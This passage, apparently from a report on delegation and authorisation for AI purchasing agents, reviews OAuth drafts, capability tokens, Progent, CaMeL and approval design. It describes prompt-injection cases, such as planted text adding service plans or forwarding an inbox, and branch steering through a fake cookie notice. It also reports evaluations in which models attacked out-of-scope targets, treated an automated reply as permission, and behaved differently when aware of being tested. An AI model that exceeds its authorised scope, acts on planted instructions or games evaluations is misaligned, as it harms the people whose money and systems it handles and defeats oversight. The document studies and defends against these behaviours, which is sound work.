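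*Transaction Tokens*, by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), defines short-lived tokens that keep track of the user and the context as a request passes between services inside one organisation's systems. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted this proposal. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, by Raut (2026), is still an individual draft, and extends the tokens to record the first agent, the current agent and the number of hand-overs. Before an agent calls the next service, it gets a replacement token whose scope can only stay the same or shrink. Organisations can also include the lowest trust rating of any agent so far, so a request from a low-rated outside agent keeps that low rating when a trusted internal agent passes it on. The record is accurate only if agents request replacement tokens, and the draft makes this mandatory only where the organisation enforces rules based on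 the chain.

Many services infer which agent is acting from the software's OAuth registration, but one registration can cover many agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore distinguishes the registered software, the principal and the acting agent, and adds a label for the type of actor, such as a person or an AI agent. The profile sets common rules for building and checking the nested `act` claim across several kinds of token. It leaves each organisation to decide whether a given agent should be allowed to act for a given person.

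Raut and McGuinness disagree about what `act` means in a transaction token. In Raut's May version, `act` stays fixed on the agent that obtained the original access token. In McGuinness's profile, the outer `act` changes when a new agent takes over. If the laptop order had passed through one company's systems, a service reading `act` would have found the purchasing agent under Raut's May version and the sub-agent under McGuinness's profile. Raut's April version also changed `act` when a new agent took over, and it kept a separate list of earlier agents. Anyone who builds on these documents now risks checking the wrong agent later.

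Even with a consistent `act` claim, a service depends on the latest issuer having copied the chain faithfully. A companion proposal, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses this with a signed receipt for each hand-over. The issuer that adds an agent signs the receipt and includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous receipt, so if a later issuer changes an old receipt, the hash no longer matches. This protects a chain that crosses several issuers, but it adds little where one server signs every receipt, because that server could rewrite them all.

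The proposal also allows partial coverage, so that organisations can adopt it gradually. Receipts must then cover the most recent hand-overs without a gap, which leaves the oldest ones uncovered. Those matter most for attribution, because they are closest to the person who gave the instruction. McGuinness notes that even a full set of receipts proves only that trusted issuers vouched for particular agents, not that the current token's scope or expiry time applied when they did so.

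*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing limits. Its `delegation_chain` claim contains a record of each delegation: who delegated, to whom, when and, optionally, under what policy. Each policy must be at least as strict as the one before it. The authorization server has to sign each record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too. With both signatures, a compromised server can't forge a delegation alone, and the agent can't plausibly deny one it made. The server can also pause to ask the user, for example when an agent delegates to a new sub-agent for the first time.

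The hard part is checking that a new policy is stricter than the old one. For lists of permissions, the server only has to confirm that everything on the new list was also on the old one. But Liu and colleagues also allow policies in languages such as Rego, where the server must establish that the new code never permits anything the old code forbids. They leave the method to whoever builds the system, which is a lot to leave open because the guarantee of narrowing depends on it. This version of the draft also covers only linear chains, so it doesn't handle two sub-agents that both delegate to the same third one.

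*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about disclosure, and defines six profiles based on two choices. An organisation first chooses what evidence supports the chain. In the declared profiles, the authorization server asserts the chain. In the verified profiles, each agent also signs its own step, and the token includes a running cryptographic summary of the steps. The organisation then chooses whether the receiving service sees the whole chain, a selection made by the authorization server, or only the current agent. The paper suggests full disclosure for an emergency change to critical infrastructure and current-agent disclosure for a bank's wire payments.

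A company might hide the chain so that suppliers don't know which agents it uses, but this also removes information that a supplier might need. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a service can't base decisions on earlier agents if it sees only the current one. Their verified profiles let an auditor check the steps later, provided somebody has kept the signed proofs.

| Draft | What it adds | Who vouches for a hand-over | Lapses unless renewed |
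|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens for agents | First agent, current agent, number of hand-overs | The organisation's token service | 23 November 2026 |
| Actor profile | Common rules for `act`, type of each actor | The token's issuer | 1 November 2026 |
| Actor receipts | A linked, signed receipt for each hand-over | The issuer that added the agent | 29 October 2026 |
| `delegation_chain` | The limits at each hand-over | The authorization server, preferably also the delegating agent | 8 December 2026 |
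| Actor-chain profiles | A choice of how much of the chain to show | The authorization server and, in verified profiles, each acting agent | 17 December 2026 |

All five were individual proposals when published between April and June 2026. They also differ on whether earlier agents should affect a decision. Liu and colleagues keep `act` for the decision and use the longer record for verification and compliance, which preserves the original rule. Prasad and colleagues want a disclosed chain to be usable in the decision too. The second approach seems more useful for the office, which might reasonably want a payment service to refuse any order that has passed through an unapproved agent.

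None of this would have stopped the service plans. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. The sub-agent's authority came properly from the office through the purchasing agent, but the planted instruction came from material the sub-agent read. A perfect delegation record would show a valid chain for all three orders. Prasad and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of a request's contents from the scope of their draft.

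### Macaroons for the laptop order

In all of these proposals, an authorization server or token service issues the new token. Macaroons, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

The method relies on a keyed hash, usually HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the code for a new message, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose the payment service issues the macaroon at the manager's request and keeps the secret key K. It starts with an identifier for the grant and adds her limits, or caveats, one at a time:

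```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "laptop grant 61")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "action = place_order")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "supplier is A or B")
t3 = HMAC(t2, "order total <= 1500 EUR")
t4 = HMAC(t3, "time < Wednesday 17:00")
```

Each code serves as the key for the next line. The purchasing agent receives the five lines of text and only the final code, t4. It now wants the sub-agent to order from Supplier A and to spend no more than €1,250 on each order, so it adds two caveats itself:

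```
t5 = HMAC(t4, "supplier is A")
t6 = HMAC(t5, "order total <= 1250 EUR")
```

The sub-agent receives all seven lines and t6. When it places an order, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the sequence and checks that it ends in t6. It then tests the order against every caveat. An order for a €1,200 laptop from Supplier A passes. A €1,490 order for a laptop with a service plan is under the manager's €1,500 cap but over the €1,250 one, so the service refuses it.

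If the sub-agent deletes the last line, the payment service will compute t5, which doesn't match the t6 that the sub-agent presents. The sub-agent would need to present t5 instead, but it can't recover t5 from t6. Adding "order total <= 9000 EUR" doesn't help either, because the stricter caveats still apply.

A new caveat can therefore only shrink the set of allowed actions. If G is the old set and C is the set of actions that satisfy the new caveat, the new set is G ∩ C, which is always a subset of G. With macaroons, nobody has to compare two policies to find out which is stricter, a problem that Liu and colleagues leave to implementers.

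The guarantee has some gaps. The purchasing agent still holds t4 and could carelessly hand that over instead, with its wider limits. The macaroon does not show who added a caveat, so it is a poor record of delegation. Its codes are also weak evidence in a dispute, since the payment service has K and could have produced any of them. To enforce the €4,500 total, the payment service still has to keep a shared count for grant 61 across every copy of the macaroon.

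Two later designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. One of them, Biscuit, is a token whose authority a holder can narrow by appending a signed block of conditions, written in a logic language based on Datalog. A service needs only the issuer's public key to verify the token, so a supplier could check tokens without being able to create them. A temporary key signs each added block, and a standard block does not by itself identify the agent that wrote it.

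In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network), every delegator signs with its own key, specifies the recipient's key and states what the recipient may do. A service can follow these signed delegations back to the key that first held the authority. Of the three, UCAN comes closest to recording who delegated what to whom, although it identifies only the keys, not who holds them.

### Signed mandates for a particular purchase

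A token with limits covers every order within those limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, goes further and ties the user's authorisation to the contents of a purchase. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements that merchants and payment companies can verify.

In the protocol's first published version, the procedure depends on whether the user is present at checkout. If the manager is present, the supplier prepares a cart with the items and prices and signs it. She reviews the cart and adds her signature, which creates a cart mandate. If anyone later changes an item or a price, her signature no longer matches. The supplier could have sold the office a €290 service plan this way only if the plan was in the cart she signed, though she might have signed it without reading.

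If she is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate she signed beforehand. It describes the purchase in ordinary language and can also specify merchants, an expiry time and whether the goods must be refundable. Requiring refundability would have ruled out the service plans, as long as the supplier described its terms correctly. Without that requirement, someone or something still has to decide whether "replace three laptops" includes a service plan, and the signature proves only that she signed those words. A third kind, the payment mandate, lets the bank and card network see that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

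Mandates give the supplier much better evidence than a log entry under the manager's account. But they don't show whether the office allowed her to spend its money, the same question Blycha and colleagues raise about access tokens. This matters a great deal when an employee buys for an organisation, but little when people shop for themselves.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a commercial system that covers the organisation's side as well. An agent can use one credential to gather information and propose a payment, but payment systems must reject that credential as permission to pay. Making the payment requires a second credential, which works once and only for a transaction that exactly matches the approved payee, amount and other details. The grant records who authorised the agent and within what limits, so a thief who copied it could not spend with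 it. This separation makes good sense, but the paper was written by executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, and is not an independent test.

### Identity or possession

Engineers have long disagreed about whether a service should look up who is making a request or check the authority that comes with it. OAuth deployments lean towards the first approach, using an authorization server that identifies the parties and applies current policy. Macaroons take the second, giving authority to whoever holds the token.

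The identity-based approach suits organisations that may need to withdraw authority after granting it. If an employee leaves or the office stops trusting an agent, an administrator updates one server, and the agent gets no new tokens. The server can also identify which agent requested each token, which helps with attribution. However, agents need the server at every hand-over, and whoever runs it can observe every hand-over. Agents can also bypass the server by sharing a token instead of exchanging it.

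Tokens that carry their own limits work between parties with no common server, and an agent can quickly narrow one for a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds. They also help with the confused deputy problem. An agent working for two offices can attach the first office's token to the first office's order, which shows the payment service whose authority the agent means to use. The agent can still attach the wrong token, but it can't combine the two offices' authority by accident. But a thief can use a stolen bearer token, and nobody can recall its copies, so the service has to check a list of revoked tokens or wait for the token to expire.

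The usual defence against token theft is to bind the token to a key, so that the agent must prove it holds the matching private key when it makes a request. McGuinness's actor profile supports this for OAuth, and UCAN builds it in. But a token that only one key can use is partly an identity credential, so the two approaches are closer in practice than the old argument implies. UCAN and the work of Liu and colleagues both combine identities with limits, although UCAN starts from a chain of limits and Liu and colleagues start from a chain of identities.

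For the office's purchase, with two agents and one authorization server, token exchange with very short-lived tokens is probably enough, and the office may already have software that supports it. The case for self-limiting tokens is stronger when a chain crosses several companies. A plain macaroon would keep the sub-agent within its limits but wouldn't show an investigator who had delegated to it, so each delegator's signature is worth the extra complexity. Even a fully signed chain leads back only to a key or an account name, so someone must have recorded, before the order went out, that the key or account belonged to the office.

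## Enforcing the limits at the moment of action

When the sub-agent places an order, its token may lead back to the office through an unbroken chain of signatures. The chain proves that the office granted some authority, but not that this order uses it properly, because a program can hold valid permission and use it for the wrong party.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. Customers could run a shared compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler wrote over the records. The operating system allowed this because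 it checked only the compiler's permission, even though the customer had no right to change that file.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the customer. The compiler's requests to the operating system contained only a file name and didn't specify which authority to use. The code was correct when programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the directory permission. Tymshare first let programs switch explicitly between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had one.

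### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

The service plans came about in much the same way. Whoever planted the text had no right to spend the office's money, but the sub-agent did. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a weakness of language models. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

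At Tymshare, the customer had to enter a file name where the compiler expected one, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence anywhere in a document. Whether it works depends on how a model responds to everything else it has read, and that response can vary from one run to the next.

Hardy's remedy covers only part of this problem. If the sub-agent holds no capability for the payroll system, planted text can't make it change a salary. But the sub-agent needs a capability to order laptops, so the remedy wouldn't have stopped the planted text from changing what it ordered. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces the capability approach all the way from the user to the tool.

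### A check outside the model

Developers can instruct a model to ignore commands in web pages and can train it to do so more reliably. Surapani and colleagues accept this as a useful first filter but not as enforcement. A model follows such instructions with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour for every possible input, and it produces no record of a policy decision. Training also rewards a measurable proxy for what developers want, and a model can learn to satisfy the proxy in unintended ways. Surapani and colleagues want a separate program to check every tool call before it takes effect.

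Security engineers usually split this program into two parts. A policy decision point compares the request with the grant and returns "allow" or "refuse". A policy enforcement point intercepts the request and applies that decision. In the laptop purchase, a gateway in front of the payment service could be the enforcement point, and a policy server run by the office could be the decision point. Bucci gives two reasons to separate them. The enforcement point can reject malformed requests before they reach the decision point, which gives attackers fewer ways to attack. An investigator can also compare the server's decisions with the gateway's actions to find any order that went through without a decision.

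A system can enforce the limits at several points, but each has a blind spot. The table adapts a comparison by Surapani and colleagues to the laptop purchase.

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The task and the proposed order | An order that the agent sends by another route |
| Around the ordering tool | Item, price and supplier | Hidden side effects, such as an automatic renewal |
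| Gateway before the payment service | Amount, account and token | Planted text that led to the order |
| Sandbox around the agent | Files and network connections | A bad order over a permitted connection |
| Payment service | The payment and the account | The agents that passed the order along |

A check close to the model has more context, but an agent can bypass it more easily. An agent can't easily avoid a check close to the payment, but that check may receive only an amount and an account number. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers of checks.

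Restrictions can be lost when a system translates a user's instructions into credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system issues a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't limit the content or recipient. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would let the agent send anything to anyone. If P is the set of acts the user approved and E is the set that the credentials and checks allow, the system needs E ⊆ P. For the laptop purchase, an OAuth token with the scope `place_order` doesn't meet this condition unless another check enforces the rule against buying other items.

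### Progent: rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place such a check between an agent and its tools. Each rule specifies a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. In simplified notation, a rule for the laptop purchase might be:

```
allow place_order when
    supplier in [A, B]
    and total <= 1500
    and items.length == 1
    and items[0] == "laptop"
```

A conventional program first looks for a rule that forbids the agent's call, then for one that allows it, and blocks the call if it finds neither. It blocks an order for a laptop and a service plan because the order contains two items. The program returns an error message to the agent, which can then order the laptop alone.

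A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. But the task may later need more permissions. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent has to open the email to learn that it must read other messages and post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate request for more permissions and the malicious one both come from text the agent has read.

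Progent lets the model propose new rules at each step, but a logic solver, not the model, checks whether they are safe. The solver tests whether the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow. If they do, the change takes effect automatically. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account, for instance, passes because it only narrows the rules, while permission to send email would widen them and so needs approval. Liu and colleagues left open how to establish that one policy is stricter than another. Progent offers one answer, because its rule language is simple enough for a solver to make the comparison.

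Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

In those tests, the system automatically approved every request to widen the rules. Shi and colleagues fairly present this as a worst case, but the headline figures therefore came from the rules that the model wrote, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to them. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of the updates were expansions.

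Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Planted text could lead the agent to prefer Supplier A's worse offer, and the order would still satisfy every rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that planted text can influence the step that updates them. The conditions also refer only to the current call, so the rules can't track the office's total spending.

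### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Progent leaves the agent's internals alone. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, changes them so that untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a program. The quarantined model reads untrusted material such as web pages, but it has no tools and can only return data. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan. For one laptop, the plan could be:

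```
offers = read_offers("Supplier A", "Supplier B")
choice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "cheapest laptop with at least 16 GB of memory", offers)
place_order(choice.product_code, quantity=1)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before the agent opens any offer, so text in an offer can't add a line that buys a service plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, meaning that the privileged model alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions.

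Planted text can still corrupt the data, for example by leading the quarantined model to return the product code of a laptop bundled with a plan. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its origin, and anything the agent derives from a supplier's page keeps the tag. Before placing the order, the interpreter can apply a policy that refuses product codes from supplier pages unless they also appear on the office's own list.

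Researchers have since examined how much these tags guarantee. In the formal model of *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), changes to untrusted data can't influence any value the system treats as trusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) used machine-checked proofs and found two gaps. If an attacker can read the details of refused requests, those details can reveal private information. Tags that follow only the data can also miss cases where untrusted data determines which branch of a plan runs. CaMeL has a strict mode to close the second gap, but the proofs don't cover that mode. *CaMeLoT* adds that CaMeL has no natural way to express a requirement about a whole run, such as that the agent must eventually cancel every order it has replaced.

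The main drawback is lost usefulness, because a planner that can't see the results has to anticipate them. That is manageable when tools have fixed inputs and outputs. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines of code and five tool calls. Foerster and colleagues extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a pop-up or a moved button can disrupt a plan. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. That is impressive for agents whose planner never sees the screen, but the loss would be noticeable in office work.

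The screen-based version is also easier to mislead. A click has no fixed meaning, so a policy can't easily tell a good click from a bad one, and Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies. They found that in an attack they call branch steering, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click on it while following its plan correctly. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model both help, but neither guarantees protection.

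For the office, which orders through tools with defined inputs, Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. CaMeL protects better against planted instructions but requires rebuilding the agent. Both need a sensible policy on what an order may contain.

### When the grant changes after the check

Progent and CaMeL check each call when the agent makes it, but many systems check only when a session starts or a server issues a credential. Bucci compares this to a software flaw called time of check to time of use, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, because by then the user may have changed the instructions or the agent may have finished the job.

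The request can change as well as the grant. Bucci describes a system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the operators fixed this with a single signature over both.

Checking again before each action shortens the time between check and action but can't eliminate it. Suppose the manager revokes the grant at 10:00:00, and the revocation takes three seconds to reach the payment service. If the service relies on its own saved copy of the grant's status, it accepts an order that arrives at 10:00:02. If it asks the office's server before every payment, it refuses the order. For Bucci, how fast a revocation spreads therefore matters less than whether the service has to obtain the current status before it acts. Even with that requirement, an order that passed the check just before 10:00:00 may still take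 effect afterwards.

Live checks take time and depend on a server that may be down. Blackburn and colleagues propose using a recently saved status for routine payments and a live check for riskier ones. An office could reserve live checks for new payees, large sums and payments it can't reverse.

Someone must decide in advance what happens if the server doesn't respond. According to Bucci, most systems carry on, although refusal should be the default. Exceptions make sense where a refusal would do more harm than a mistaken approval, as with emergency access to medical records. The laptop order should follow the default, because waiting until the afternoon would do the office little harm and a wrong order may be impossible to return. The agent can keep comparing prices in the meantime.

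Revoking the grant doesn't cancel an order already sent, and a timeout can leave it unclear whether the order went through. Services often detect duplicates by an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request. Zhou and Zhang point out that, after a timeout, an agent may instead revise its plan and order from another supplier, which has no way to recognise the order as a second attempt.

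### The budget race

Several agents that share a limit can still exceed it together, even with a current grant and a fresh check before every order. Suppose the office has already spent €2,980 of its €4,500 on two orders of €1,490 each. The purchasing agent asks two sub-agents, one for each supplier, to find the third laptop, and each finds one for €1,490 with a service plan included.

| Step | Event | Total spent |
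|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first sub-agent reads a remaining balance of €1,520 | €2,980 |
| 2 | The second sub-agent reads a remaining balance of €1,520 | €2,980 |
| 3 | The first sub-agent spends €1,490 | €4,470 |
| 4 | The second sub-agent spends €1,490 | €5,960 |

Each order is below the €1,500 cap and below the balance its sub-agent read, yet the office ends up €1,460 over its limit with one laptop too many. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction in either sub-agent. The overspend grows with the number of agents. Ten sub-agents that read the balance at the same moment could bring the total to €2,980 + 10 × €1,490 = €17,880.

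Reserving the money first, as Zhou and Zhang propose, prevents this. For the office's budget, the step could look like this:

```
in one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + amount <= 4500:
        reserved = reserved + amount
        allow the order
    else:
        refuse
```

For the first request, the program calculates 2,980 + 0 + 1,490 = 4,470, which is within the limit, so it reserves €1,490. For the second, it calculates 2,980 + 1,490 + 1,490 = 5,960 and refuses the request. The result is the same whichever sub-agent comes first. When the supplier confirms the order, the program moves the €1,490 from "reserved" to "spent". If the supplier rejects it, the money becomes available again. After a timeout, the money stays reserved, which also prevents an agent from spending it twice by switching to the other supplier.

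In the system that Blackburn and colleagues describe, an agent gains nothing by skipping the reservation, because the system issues the single-use payment credential only after reserving the funds. The race would return, however, if the two suppliers used different payment services, each with its own count.

Limits on combined actions are easier to enforce for money than for information, because amounts can be added up and reserved from a balance. Surapani and colleagues list such limits among the main unsolved problems of agent authorisation, and many of the combinations they have in mind involve information. For example, an assistant with permission to read a calendar, location data and email can infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. There is no obvious equivalent of a balance for limiting such inferences.

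### Models that exceed their scope without an attacker

Evaluations in 2026 found that models go beyond their authorised scope even without prompt injection or any other attempt to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. By cheating, AISI means that a model pursues the goal of its task through actions that the rules forbid or that lie outside the permitted scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that AISI tested attempted this at least some of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

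In September, AISI published its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then stated explicitly that the model could target only a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet.

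These rates don't predict how the released product behaves in an office, because the tests took place entirely in a simulation and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since a model may behave differently when it detects signs that its surroundings aren't real. The figures also count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness to exceed the scope. AISI still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

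By contrast, OpenAI's own tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card rate the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust to prompt injection and less likely to make unauthorised transactions.

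Both sets of findings can be true, because a model can behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in a hacking exercise with its safeguards off. The laptop purchase is closer to OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI was assessing its own product and acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show. This awareness may be increasing in newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that two newer models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

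In the AISI evaluation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that even a plain "yes" authorises an action only if it comes from someone with the authority to approve it. The check outside the model therefore has to establish who sent the reply and what they were entitled to allow.

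## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Under the rule for the laptop purchase, the manager must approve non-refundable orders. Suppose the agent asks her about one while she is boarding a train, and her phone shows only "Supplier A, €1,490, approve?" She taps "yes". The office now has a record that the right person gave permission, but she didn't know that the price included a service plan, so she had no way to judge the purchase. If the office later blames her for the €290, it will be holding her responsible for a mistake that the approval step gave nobody a real chance to stop.

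Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person meets two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the person could have changed the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. The manager could have refused, so she had control, but she lacked knowledge. A clerk who notices the service plan but has no authority to reject it has knowledge without control.

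The opinion article *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by the lawyer Artzt and the AI researcher deVadoss, offers a practical version of the same test. They consider oversight meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. An office could check all three for each kind of approval it asks for. The manager on the train had the authority and perhaps the time, but not the information.

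### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can meet both conditions when a machine learns. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour through experience, after it has left the manufacturer.
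3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then fully predict or control what it does.
4. For some of the harm these machines cause, therefore, nobody is responsible.

The second step only partly applies to today's agents, because the model usually stays the same while the agent works. But the agent's actions also depend on text that nobody in the office has read, so the third step still holds to some extent.

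Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines a weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

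Both arguments seem to require too much. If "know how it will behave" means predicting the particular act, dog owners wouldn't be responsible for bites either. We expect owners to know that dogs sometimes bite, and the office can likewise know that planted text sometimes misleads agents, even if nobody foresaw a service plan. Sparrow's argument by elimination also tests only whether one party deserves all the blame, when several may each deserve some.

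### Control without approving every step

In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to close the gap with an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Their tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their tracing condition requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

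Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. An agent that stops shopping once a technician has repaired the old laptops tracks the manager's reasons, even if it never asks her anything. The sub-agent that bought the service plans failed the tracking condition because it responded to the planted text instead of her wish for working machines at a sensible price.

A signed order can be attributed to the office even if nobody there understood that a web page could redirect the agent, but tracing also requires someone to have understood that risk. The account is weakest on tracking, which has no agreed measure. It is unclear how reliably an agent must respond to people's reasons, or whose reasons count when the manager and the finance department disagree.

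Another reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for the choice to delegate. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though the driver had little control at that moment, because the driver earlier chose to drink. Artzt and deVadoss apply similar reasoning to organisations, arguing that an organisation's legal duties should follow from its choice to let an agent act without prior human review. The organisation should define the agent's authority in advance, and if several parties are involved, they should agree explicitly who is responsible for what.

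This is the more useful reply for an office, which chooses the agent, sets its limits and gets the benefit. It works less well for an employee whose employer requires her to use the agent, because she didn't make the choice. It also doesn't establish fault, since an office could delegate with reasonable care and still get a bad result. Whether the office then owes anything depends on legal tests such as negligence.

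### The safety driver in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and the company behind it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegation chains could include human experts to absorb blame in this way.

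A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and the system, and she could take over at any time by braking or steering.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the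 car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The warning therefore came too late for Vasquez to respond usefully, but the investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

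Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone because only the person closest to the machine faced charges. It doesn't fit the term perfectly, since Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. She controlled where she looked, but Uber decided that one person should watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, with little to do and no dependable alarm. It seems right to hold both responsible for what they controlled. An office that designs an approval process is in a position like Uber's, because it decides how often its staff must pay attention and what they see when they do.

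### How people answer approval prompts

An approver has an advantage over a safety driver because the software stops and waits for an answer. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* believed they read permission requests carefully. But users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate suggests that many users don't read the requests carefully.

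That figure alone proves little, because most of the prompts are for safe commands that people should approve. A controlled study in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise in which one prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve".

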